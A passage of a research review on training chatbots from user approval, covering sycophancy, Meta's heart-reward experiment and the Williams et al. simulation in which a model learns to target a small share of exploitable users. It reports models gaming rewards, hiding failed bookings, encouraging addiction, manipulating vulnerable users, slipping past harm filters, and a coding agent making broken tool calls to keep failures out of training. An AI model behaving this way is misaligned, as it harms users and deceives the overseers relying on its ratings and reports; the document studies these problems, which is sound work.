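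OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B test results look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It also planned to revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", because it had concluded that it had focused too much on the short term. Long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, but a later judgement at least gives users time to discover that the advice was bad.

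### Meta's experiment with hearts

OpenAI didn't publish its reward weights or say how much each one changed the model. Meta reported both for its experiment with "Love" reactions. Han and colleagues used their reward model for these reactions to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and training made similar answers more likely, with the usual KL penalty.

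The three trained versions differed only in the reward weight on hearts. Live A/B tests measured the change in hearts, while offline tests on fixed sets of prompts measured helpfulness and safety.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts (live) | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
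| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million prompts to about 1,100 in one case and 1,280 in the other. The larger increase is clearly distinguishable from chance, but the smaller one only barely is, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 18.7%.

Han and colleagues report the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are a poor guide because the scores come from a Bradley–Terry model, in which only differences between scores are meaningful. The aggressive version scored 0.25 below the baseline, which implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time, a real but fairly modest loss. Safety violations rose by about the same amount in both versions, so even the small weight on hearts was enough to increase them.

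Part of the reason is that the reward model sometimes penalised valid refusals. Users seldom give a heart to a refusal, even a valid one, and the training data recorded every message without a heart as a 0. Han and colleagues tried removing unsafe examples with a simple classifier, but this barely helped, so they relied on the safety reward to compensate. Judging by the violations, it didn't fully compensate.

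The most visible fault was that the trained model began to overuse farewells such as "bye, sending love!" Users often give a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received one. The reward model had learned only that farewells and hearts go together, although a farewell doesn't cause the affection. In one conversation with the aggressive version, a user typed gibberish several times and got a warm farewell each time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Cursor's coding agent showed the same general kind of reward hacking when it avoided penalties by asking questions instead of editing.

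The way Meta combined its rewards may have made the hack easier. Each reward model had its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model apparently never scored the answers that were scored for hearts. Under the formula at the start of this discussion, a misplaced goodbye would also have received a low helpfulness score, which would have counted against its score for hearts.

Training on hearts mostly changed the chatbot's personality. Its answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but stayed almost the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

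Meta's reward model still predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained on hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. After training on hearts, the average score was 18% above the baseline for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one. Hearts actually rose by less, 9.7% and 28%, but the uncertainty is wide enough to cover the difference. The reward model therefore kept predicting approval reasonably well while helpfulness fell, so a better predictor of hearts would not have solved that problem.

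### Do people really prefer sycophantic answers?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or condemned what they had done. Those whose actions it endorsed rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends.

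The comparison in the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues was too lopsided to show cleanly that people prefer what harms them. The researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Most people would rather hear that they acted acceptably, and presumably some of them had. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and say that people often took neutral answers as approval.

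*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. Three were instructed to put accuracy first while remaining respectful, to be gently agreeable, or to be strongly agreeable. The fourth was the default chatbot, with no special instructions. In a benchmark where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 82% of the time, the default 60% and the strongly agreeable version 9%.

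Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. On five-point scales, they rated the accuracy-first version 0.78 points lower than the default for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The two agreeable versions did no better than the default. The study doesn't show whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the chatbot expressed it. It also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so it doesn't show anyone choosing a wrong answer over a right one.

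*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence that users want only so much agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,510 people decisions to make, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger, and had them discuss some of these with a chatbot. When the chatbot had instructions meant to mimic products like ChatGPT, 62% of the considerations it raised supported what the person was already inclined to do. When it was instructed to be more sycophantic, 77% did. People found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models and found no trend towards greater sycophancy since 2024.

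Despite its bias, the ordinary chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, and it made answers more accurate where a correct one existed. The more sycophantic version had no clear effect on how far apart people's choices were, yet people rated its usefulness only 0.07 of a point lower. A developer relying on those ratings would have had little warning that the moderating effect had almost disappeared.

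People can recognise sycophancy when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), raters gave highly sycophantic chatbots much higher scores than less sycophantic ones on a questionnaire about traits such as uncritical agreement. But in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), where nobody drew attention to sycophancy, most novices working on a technical problem couldn't tell a sycophantic assistant from a less sycophantic one, and rated both as highly helpful and reliable. Clicking a thumbs-up button is closer to the second situation, because users aren't asked about sycophancy.

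Together, the experiments suggest that user approval rises as a blunt chatbot becomes more agreeable and then levels off, perhaps near the agreeableness of today's products. That ought to limit how sycophantic a model becomes. But training follows the reward model's predictions of approval, and a reward model that has learned to favour agreement may keep rewarding more of it after users' actual approval has stopped rising.

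### Can other rewards keep approval in check?

One argument for still using approval is that expert annotation has biases too. Han and colleagues argue that expert annotators follow guidelines that may not reflect what ordinary users want. A user who clicks thumbs-down has often found a real fault, and OpenAI still described the signal as useful after the GPT-4o incident. On this view, approval is harmless as one of several rewards if the others are strong enough to keep it from dominating.

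Meta's results give this some support. Hearts and helpfulness were generally positively correlated, so much of what pleased users was also good by the annotators' standards. The moderate version gained hearts and lost only a little helpfulness, and the researchers saw none of the repetitive goodbyes that the aggressive version produced. They found that trying several reward weights was an effective way to limit the damage.

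Even so, the moderate version was less safe than the baseline and used "bye" nearly three times as often, and its gain in hearts might be close to zero. It looks balanced mainly when compared with the aggressive version. GPT-4o also had a primary reward that restrained sycophancy, until an update shifted the balance without anyone at OpenAI measuring the result. A weight that is safe for one model may stop being safe when the developer changes something else.

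Han and colleagues suggest training for hearts only among answers that the helpfulness model already rates highly, instead of using the weighted mixture. In the restaurant example, a minimum primary reward of 0.7 would rule out the flattering answer, however much the user might have liked it. This works only if flattering answers get a low primary reward. The reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested scored agreeing with a false belief above correcting it on about a third of prompts. On those prompts, a minimum score could let the flattering answer through and exclude the candid one.

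## Can a model learn to exploit a small minority of users?

Most people would give a chatbot a low rating for encouraging them to gamble, but a few would give it a high one. A model that can identify these few users gets the most approval by encouraging only them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that a model can learn to target users this way in simulation, even when only 2% of users reward harmful answers.

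### Four simulated settings

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained Meta model with 8 billion weights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote 128,000 opening prompts on 28 topics. In each round, the chatbot replied to a sample of these prompts, and another language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these conversations with KTO and used the updated version in the next round.

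At first, every simulated user was exploitable, meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval.

| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | To encourage the habit, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | Asks for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool fails | To hide the failure |
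| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, which made users likelier to try it |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals their opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to the lottery talked about selling medicine from her pharmacy to pay for tickets. The trained model called this a "temporary loan" and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice.

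In the booking setting, users couldn't see the error and tended to give low ratings when the chatbot admitted it. The model learned to say the booking had gone through, to ask for more details as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of going. The advice setting is the least realistic, because simulated users who did the harmful thing then had a good experience and rated the chatbot more highly.

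### Why 2% can be enough

Therapy users probably wouldn't all reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues divided them into two groups. Notes given to the chatbot described exploitable users as gullible or too dependent on it, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

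Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an honest answer scores 0.8 with ordinary users and 0.3 with exploitable ones, while a harmful answer scores 0.2 with ordinary users and 0.9 with exploitable ones. A model that can tell the two groups apart scores highest by giving the harmful answer only to exploitable users.

| Behaviour | Ordinary users (98%) | Exploitable users (2%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
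| Always honest | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.790 |
| Always harmful | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.214 |
| Targeted | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.802 |

If the model harms only the exploitable users, its average score is 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802, which is 0.012 higher than if it were honest with everyone. Its score would be much lower if it harmed all users.

That small advantage is an average over all users. In a conversation with an exploitable user, the harmful answer scores 0.6 higher. The exp(R/β) rule for ideal RLHF applies to each prompt separately, so its result doesn't depend on the share of exploitable users. With β at 0.1, an answer that the original model gives an exploitable user 1% of the time would rise to about 80%. The trained model would almost never give an ordinary user the same answer. If fewer users are exploitable, training has fewer examples to learn from, but the same behaviour still scores highest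 with those users.

This assumes that the model can recognise exploitable users. With these scores, a mistake loses as much as a success gains, so harming a user raises the expected score only when that user is more likely than not to be exploitable. If 2% of users are exploitable, a cue has to be more than 49 times as common among them as among everyone else to meet that condition. The notes about gullibility easily exceeded that ratio.

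Williams and colleagues also tried other cues. When exploitable users had red belongings and the others had blue ones, the model learned to target users by favourite colour, and did so faster than with the notes about gullibility. When there were no notes and the opening messages differed only subtly, the model had difficulty targeting exploitable users in one-turn conversations but not in two-turn ones. When the openings were identical, it could distinguish users only by the rest of the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with others.

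In these follow-up experiments, however, half of the users were exploitable. With that share in the example above, harmful behavior toward users who showed a cue would increase the model's average reward even if the cue was only slightly more common among exploitable users. The experiments therefore show that a model can pick up arbitrary cues, but they don't show that weak cues would be enough to target a 2% minority.

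The researchers also had a model trained with 10% exploitable users write out its reasoning before answering. One user, a restaurant owner, had been off methamphetamine for three days and was struggling to stay awake at work. When he was described in the notes as dependent on the chatbot, the model wrote that he needed the drug to keep his job. When he was described as open to other ways of managing stress, it wrote a plan to help him avoid a relapse. The reasoning almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user, although training had never involved written reasoning. Such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but anyone checking it for openly stated bad intentions would usually have found expressions of concern for the user instead.

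### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues mixed public safety datasets into every round of training, but this did little to reduce the harm in therapy, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. General safety examples probably include few users who are grateful for harmful advice, so they may not teach the model how to treat those users.

Filtering worked better, with GPT-4o-mini reading the conversations before each round and removing any it judged harmful. The researchers tried guiding its judgements with a general instruction, a written set of principles or a five-point scale of harm. They also tried counting the removed conversations as thumbs-down. These filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was clearly the best. In the therapy and politics settings, GPT-4o-mini removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model being trained learned harmful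 behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

In the booking setting, filtering could stop the model from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded, but the model then learned to discourage the user from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge often missed this, even though the researchers had shown it the failed tool calls and told it that hiding errors was deceptive. A more capable judge might catch it, but training will still reinforce any harmful behaviour that the judge misses and users like.

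### Why standard tests missed the harm

The researchers gave the trained models two sycophancy tests and a toxicity test. One sycophancy test adds a user's opinion to a quiz question and checks whether the answer becomes less accurate. The other asks for feedback on a poem, an argument or a maths solution, and checks whether the feedback is kinder when the user says they like the work or wrote it. In the toxicity test, the model completes unfinished sentences.

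Training often didn't change the models' test scores, even when every user had been exploitable. When 2% of therapy users were exploitable, the trained model scored the same as the original. The tests didn't include the kind of user the model had learned to target, so they didn't trigger the harmful behaviour. Adding safety data improved some models' scores without making them less harmful in therapy, so a developer relying on the scores would have thought the problem was shrinking.

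However, the harmful behaviour appeared in situations not used in training. A model trained only in the advice setting also lied about failed bookings.

An A/B test based on approval wouldn't help, because the model that targets exploitable users would score slightly higher than the honest one. Reading real conversations is more promising, and language-model judges could detect the open encouragement in therapy. But a random sample of 100 conversations would include only two exploitable users on average, with a 13% chance of including none.

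### How much can simulated users show?

Real users may not rate answers as these simulated ones did. Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that targeting can emerge, not how often it does, and that only a small minority of users has to behave like the exploitable ones for it to happen. Some people give high ratings to answers that validate them, some rate an answer before its consequences appear, and most can't see what a chatbot does behind the scenes. Repeating the experiment with real people would be expensive, and could be unethical in a setting such as therapy.

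This is a good answer to doubts about how many users are exploitable, but the simulation made targeting easier in other ways. Every conversation received a rating, whereas real users rate very few. The notes in the main experiment practically identified the exploitable users. Approval was the only reward, without the usual scores for safety and correctness. In the example above, a safety penalty of more than 0.6 on the harmful answer would make honesty the better choice with every user.

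Williams and colleagues also cite a study with real people, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which trained models with 7 billion weights to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. In the study, 35 people judged the answers and 10 students judged the programs. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments. RLHF barely improved correctness, but the judges approved the output more often and accepted many more wrong answers.

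| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests as reward | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the reading model made up more convincing evidence for its wrong answers, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests people tended to try.

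A later review casts doubt on whether ordinary RLHF caused this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the reading questions became unanswerable. The reward model never saw the passage. Training therefore couldn't reliably reward correct answers, but it could still reward persuasive ones. When the reviewers repeated the training with a newer model, the general reward model and full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Carroll was also a lead author of the targeting study, which had relied on the evidence this review weakens.

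Wen and colleagues told the reviewers that the limited information was deliberate, because human evaluators often can't check everything either. The paper hadn't mentioned this. The reviewers found that the programming model's training had also cut off about a third of the prompts, but they didn't retrain the model or repeat the human study. Even so, real people accepted more wrong answers after this particular training, which is some evidence about rewards from people who can't check the facts, such as users who can't see that a booking failed. The judges didn't include an identifiable vulnerable minority, so the study didn't test whether a model learns to target one.

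*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a result much like the booking lies, again with simulated users. Its shopping chatbot could see product details that customers couldn't. Training on immediate ratings made customers more satisfied while their purchases suited them less, and one model falsely claimed that two products had 8K resolution. When customers gave their ratings after seeing how the purchase turned out, both satisfaction and usefulness rose. Delayed ratings won't help, though, with users who never realise that the advice was bad.

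There is some evidence that what pleases simulated users can also please real ones. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models, each with 8 billion weights, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful content, such as misleading claims, increased in 9 of 10 cases. When real people compared product descriptions from one of the trained models with those from the original, they chose the trained model's 520 times out of 925. But the share of misleading descriptions had risen only from 2.3% to 2.6%, so people may just have preferred the writing.

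### Newer models and live products

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the 2% result, either with a newer model or with real users. In the original study, harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion weights, so the general problem isn't limited to Llama. However, those runs didn't test whether the larger models would target a small minority of users.

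Newer models can exploit a user's vulnerability without being trained to do so. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, asked 15 models for advice on everyday choices, then secretly instructed each to promote the option it hadn't recommended. In one case, an airline customer short of money had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. One model had recommended the refund all 20 times. When instructed to promote the voucher, it used the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

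Twelve of the 15 models used distress or money problems in this way. Across the nine open models, customers who mentioned money problems were exploited 10.4 percentage points more often than those who said money wasn't an issue. Customers who said they knew little about the subject were exploited slightly less often than those who said they knew a lot. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol promoted the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of replies. The study shows that many models can already adapt pressure to a vulnerable person, but it doesn't show that feedback taught them to, because the goal came from an instruction rather than user ratings.

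In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, and found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. These users were in crisis, and aren't necessarily the ones who reward harmful answers. But if a group that small were exploitable, targeting it would raise the average score in the example by only 0.002, which would be very hard to notice.

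In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated interactions, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or taking over their personal decisions. Approval was also above average when users had visibly adopted false beliefs, but below average when they had acted on Claude's advice or drafts in ways they often regretted. This suggests some real ratings favour harmful answers, but it doesn't show that Claude learned to seek such ratings, because the researchers couldn't see how the same users would have rated a better answer.

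They also tested how a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness would rate such answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit them, generated 32 responses to each, and used the reward model to choose among the responses. The harmful share changed little as the number of responses to choose from grew. The reward model therefore didn't strongly favour these answers, as raw thumbs ratings might, but it didn't reliably discourage them either.

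Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. One of these platforms was run by Chai Research, which had described training its chatbots for engagement. This suggests that training on feedback may have contributed to the harm, but companion apps may also attract more vulnerable users. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare how a model treats vulnerable users before and after training on their feedback, and no company appears to have published such a comparison.

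## How does a model's output change the data it learns from next?

A deployed model influences its own future training data in three ways. It determines which outputs users see, and users can only rate what they see. It can change what users want or believe, which changes how they rate later answers. Its text can also return as training data through chat logs or the web.

The evidence is stronger for some of these loops than for others. Cursor has seen the selection loop in a live product, and researchers have reproduced the text loop in small language models. For the loop through users' beliefs, separate experiments have shown that chatbots can change people's views and that people's ratings change chatbots. It is still mostly an inference that these two effects reinforce each other over repeated updates.

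### Users can only rate what they see

Exposure bias is the distortion that arises when a system gets feedback only on the outputs it shows. Cursor's Tab, for instance, learns to withhold suggestions with less than a 25% chance of acceptance. Suppose programmers would accept a certain kind of suggestion 40% of the time, but the model behaves as if the figure were 20%. It withholds the suggestion and so gets no feedback that could correct the error. If it instead shows a suggestion that programmers accept only 20% of the time, their rejections soon correct it. Errors of excessive caution therefore tend to last longer than errors of overconfidence.

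One remedy is exploration, which means sometimes showing an output that looks unpromising to learn whether people want it. Tab's training method does some of this automatically, because the model samples at random from its options according to their probabilities. But as training pushes an option's probability towards zero, the model samples it less often.

In a live example of the selection loop, Cursor's coding agent kept its failures out of the training data by making broken tool calls.

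### When does repeated retraining settle?

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) formalized the general problem mathematically. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Ordinary machine learning assumes a fixed distribution of data. Perdomo and colleagues instead write the distribution as D(θ), where θ stands for the weights of the deployed model. Retraining then follows this rule:

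θ(next) = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ(current))

Here z is a piece of data and ℓ is the loss, or error. The new model is the best one for the data that resulted from deploying the old model. Deploying the new model changes the data slightly, and the next round starts.

A case with one variable shows what can happen. Suppose a video site predicts how many minutes a day people will spend on cookery videos, and promotes the videos more when the prediction is higher. If the prediction is x, people actually watch for 1 + e·x minutes, where e measures how strongly the prediction affects them. Retraining sets the new prediction to the observed average, so next = 1 + e × current. Starting from zero:

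| Round | e = 0.5 | e = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 15.9 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 57.3 |

When e is 0.5, each round halves the prediction's distance from 2, the value at which the prediction produces exactly the outcome it predicts (1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2). When e is 1.1, each step is 10% larger than the one before. The equation sets no limit on this growth, though on a real site it would stop when people ran out of time.

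Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model. The loss function determines γ and β. With a larger γ, the loss rises more steeply as the model moves away from its best setting, so the model moves less when the data shift. With a larger β, the slope of the loss responds more sharply to changes in the data or the model. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the cookery example, with squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is that e is less than 1.

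When the condition fails, retraining can also cycle through the same predictions. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining settles in a broader class of problems when it also uses data from earlier rounds. In the one-variable case, averaging the last two rounds stops the growing swings that occur when e is −1.1, but not the runaway growth when e is 1.1. Another option is to deploy a random mixture of models. According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), a stable mixture exists however strongly the models affect the data.

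A stable model can have a higher error than an unstable one. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the true chance by 0.2 points. A forecast of 75% is stable because it makes the true chance 75%. A forecast of 83% raises the true chance to only 77%, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 compared with 0.188) because a more biased coin is easier to predict.

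This theory describes what can happen with chatbots, but it doesn't predict what will. Large neural networks don't meet its conditions on the loss, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that a model isn't guaranteed to settle if any one of the conditions fails. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, but people remember what earlier models told them. Nobody appears to have estimated ε for a chatbot.

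### Changing users instead of serving them

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a learning system will change people to improve its own performance. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. The shift can be welcome, as when a collision alarm leads drivers to avoid the crash it predicted. But a news site can predict clicks more accurately either by learning what its readers like or by making them more predictable, for instance by driving away those with unusual tastes.

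An incentive to change users may exist even if a system never learns to act on it. Krueger and colleagues studied this in a small test where a program had to predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero. Predicting zero for both gave the lowest average squared error in the current round. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them raised that error by at least 0.25, but it also stopped the other number from varying in the next round, which made that number fully predictable.

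Under ordinary training, the learners almost never learned to make their own task easier, because each update counted only the current error. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often did learn to make their task easier, because those that did had lower errors and the outer loop copied them.

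An algorithm can learn to favor actions that raise later rewards even without an outer loop. In a second test, one action gave more reward immediately but reduced the reward in the next round. The researchers set a Q-learning algorithm to ignore all future reward, but in three of five runs it still chose the action that led to more reward later 80–90% of the time. Its current choices were correlated with its previous ones, so it credited the current action with a benefit that came from the previous one.

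Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. They assumed that seeing an article made readers more interested in similar ones, and that readers who disliked the top article used the service less. In 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders more than 60% accurate, so the problem could grow as systems improve. Rotating the learners among separate environments, so that none benefited from its own influence, worked in the two small tests but not in the recommender.

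A developer that repeatedly A/B tests checkpoints and keeps the winner is running a similar outer loop. If each test lasts long enough for a checkpoint to influence its users, a checkpoint could win by making them easier to please. This complicates OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, because a later rating also gives the model more time to influence users in ways that raise its score.

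No experiment with a language model appears to have tested this directly. The closest is the advice setting in Williams and colleagues' simulation, where the chatbot earned higher ratings by making users more likely to try something harmful.

### What recommender systems do to people

Recommender systems have learned from their users' behaviour for years, so they provide the best field evidence on how much a system changes the people it learns from, though the results are mixed.

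In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three of them, participants saw a starting video about gun control or the minimum wage, then repeatedly chose the next video from four recommendations. Three of the four took the same side as the last video for one group, while the other group got an even split.

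The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. In the fourth experiment, increasingly extreme videos had no substantial effect on attitudes either. But each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and the experiments couldn't rule out effects from long exposure or on small, vulnerable groups.

Longer experiments on real platforms have also found little effect. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers substantially reduced how much people saw from politically like-minded sources and concluded that these sources weren't polarising. Guess and colleagues tested the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram and found no significant effect on how people felt about their political opponents between two weeks and three months into the experiment. However, *Engagement,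 user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports that Twitter users felt worse about the other side immediately after reading tweets chosen by the engagement-based algorithm than after reading the latest tweets from accounts they followed.

The strongest evidence of a lasting effect comes from the same platform, now called X. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). The experiment had 4,965 participants, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. Switching the algorithm on increased engagement and moved users' opinions in a conservative direction. Users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans favour, according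 to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds X's 'For You' Algorithm Skews Exposure Right*. The researchers detected no effect on which party users identified with.

Switching the algorithm off had little effect on people's views, partly because the algorithm had already led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following in the chronological feed. This may also explain some of the null results at Meta. An experiment that switches an algorithm off can't show whether earlier exposure had already changed people.

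For a system that learns from behaviour, those new follows become training data. A ranking model trained on them would predict that these users like conservative activists, although an earlier version of the algorithm had introduced the users to those activists. But the experiment measured only the algorithm's effect on users. The algorithm wasn't retrained on their changed behaviour to test whether the effect grew.

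### When a model's text comes back as training data

A model can also affect its successors without changing what anyone thinks, because people publish its text and the next model trains on it. If a company trains on its own chat logs, the text can reach the next model without being published on the web.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) use the term "model collapse" for the damage caused by training models on model output. A model first forgets rare material, and later its output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

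A model's output changes the data it learns from next mainly through sampling. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of someone who rolls a fair die ten times, never rolls a 2, and then makes a new die that matches the results. Neither the new die nor any die copied from it can ever show a 2. Ten rolls miss at least one face about 73% of the time. More data slows the process. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that, for simple word distributions, how long a model keeps producing a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text. Names and facts that appear only a few times therefore disappear first.

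Shumailov and colleagues tested how training on model-written text affects OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million weights. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on that dataset, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Training on the real articles had reduced it from 115 to 34. Later generations trained without any original data did worse by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

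*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) objects that developers don't normally throw away old data. Using language models with 9 to 125 million weights and a collection of simple children's stories, it compares two methods. One replaces the data in each generation, and the other adds new synthetic text to everything collected so far. Replacing the data made the models steadily worse, but when data accumulated, the error stayed the same or fell. The benefit didn't come only from having more data, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when all their data was replaced with a synthetic dataset that grew to match the size of the accumulated one.

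Their proof for simple linear models shows why. When new data replaces the old, each generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of generations. When new data is added to the old, the i-th generation's error counts only 1/i² as much, because it is diluted among all the earlier data. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, however many generations follow.

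This is strong evidence against the prediction that AI-written text on the web will inevitably ruin future models, but the models were tiny, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" stories. In a test of accumulation with image models, the generated faces still varied in major features such as gender but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that mixing in synthetic data is safe only up to a limit that depends on the task.

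### Training on the outputs that users pick

Users usually filter a chatbot's text before it reaches a training set, by copying or rating the answers they like and ignoring the rest. This selection is especially visible with image generators. Midjourney offers four pictures for each prompt, and the public dataset JourneyDB collects the ones that users chose to enlarge.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each model trains only on the outputs users chose from the previous model. The model offers K outputs, and a user picks output x with probability proportional to exp(r(x)), where r(x) is how much users like it. When K is large, one round of training multiplies the probability of each output by exp(r(x)) and rescales. After t rounds, the factor is exp(t·r(x)). RLHF gives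 the same distribution when β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model, is 1/t, but here nobody trained a reward model.

Over many updates, a preference too weak to matter in one update can determine which answer the model usually gives. In the restaurant example, ten rounds of selection would raise the flattering answer's share from 20% to 40%, and fifty rounds would raise it to 97%. A single round of RLHF produced the same shares with β at 0.1 and 0.02, respectively.

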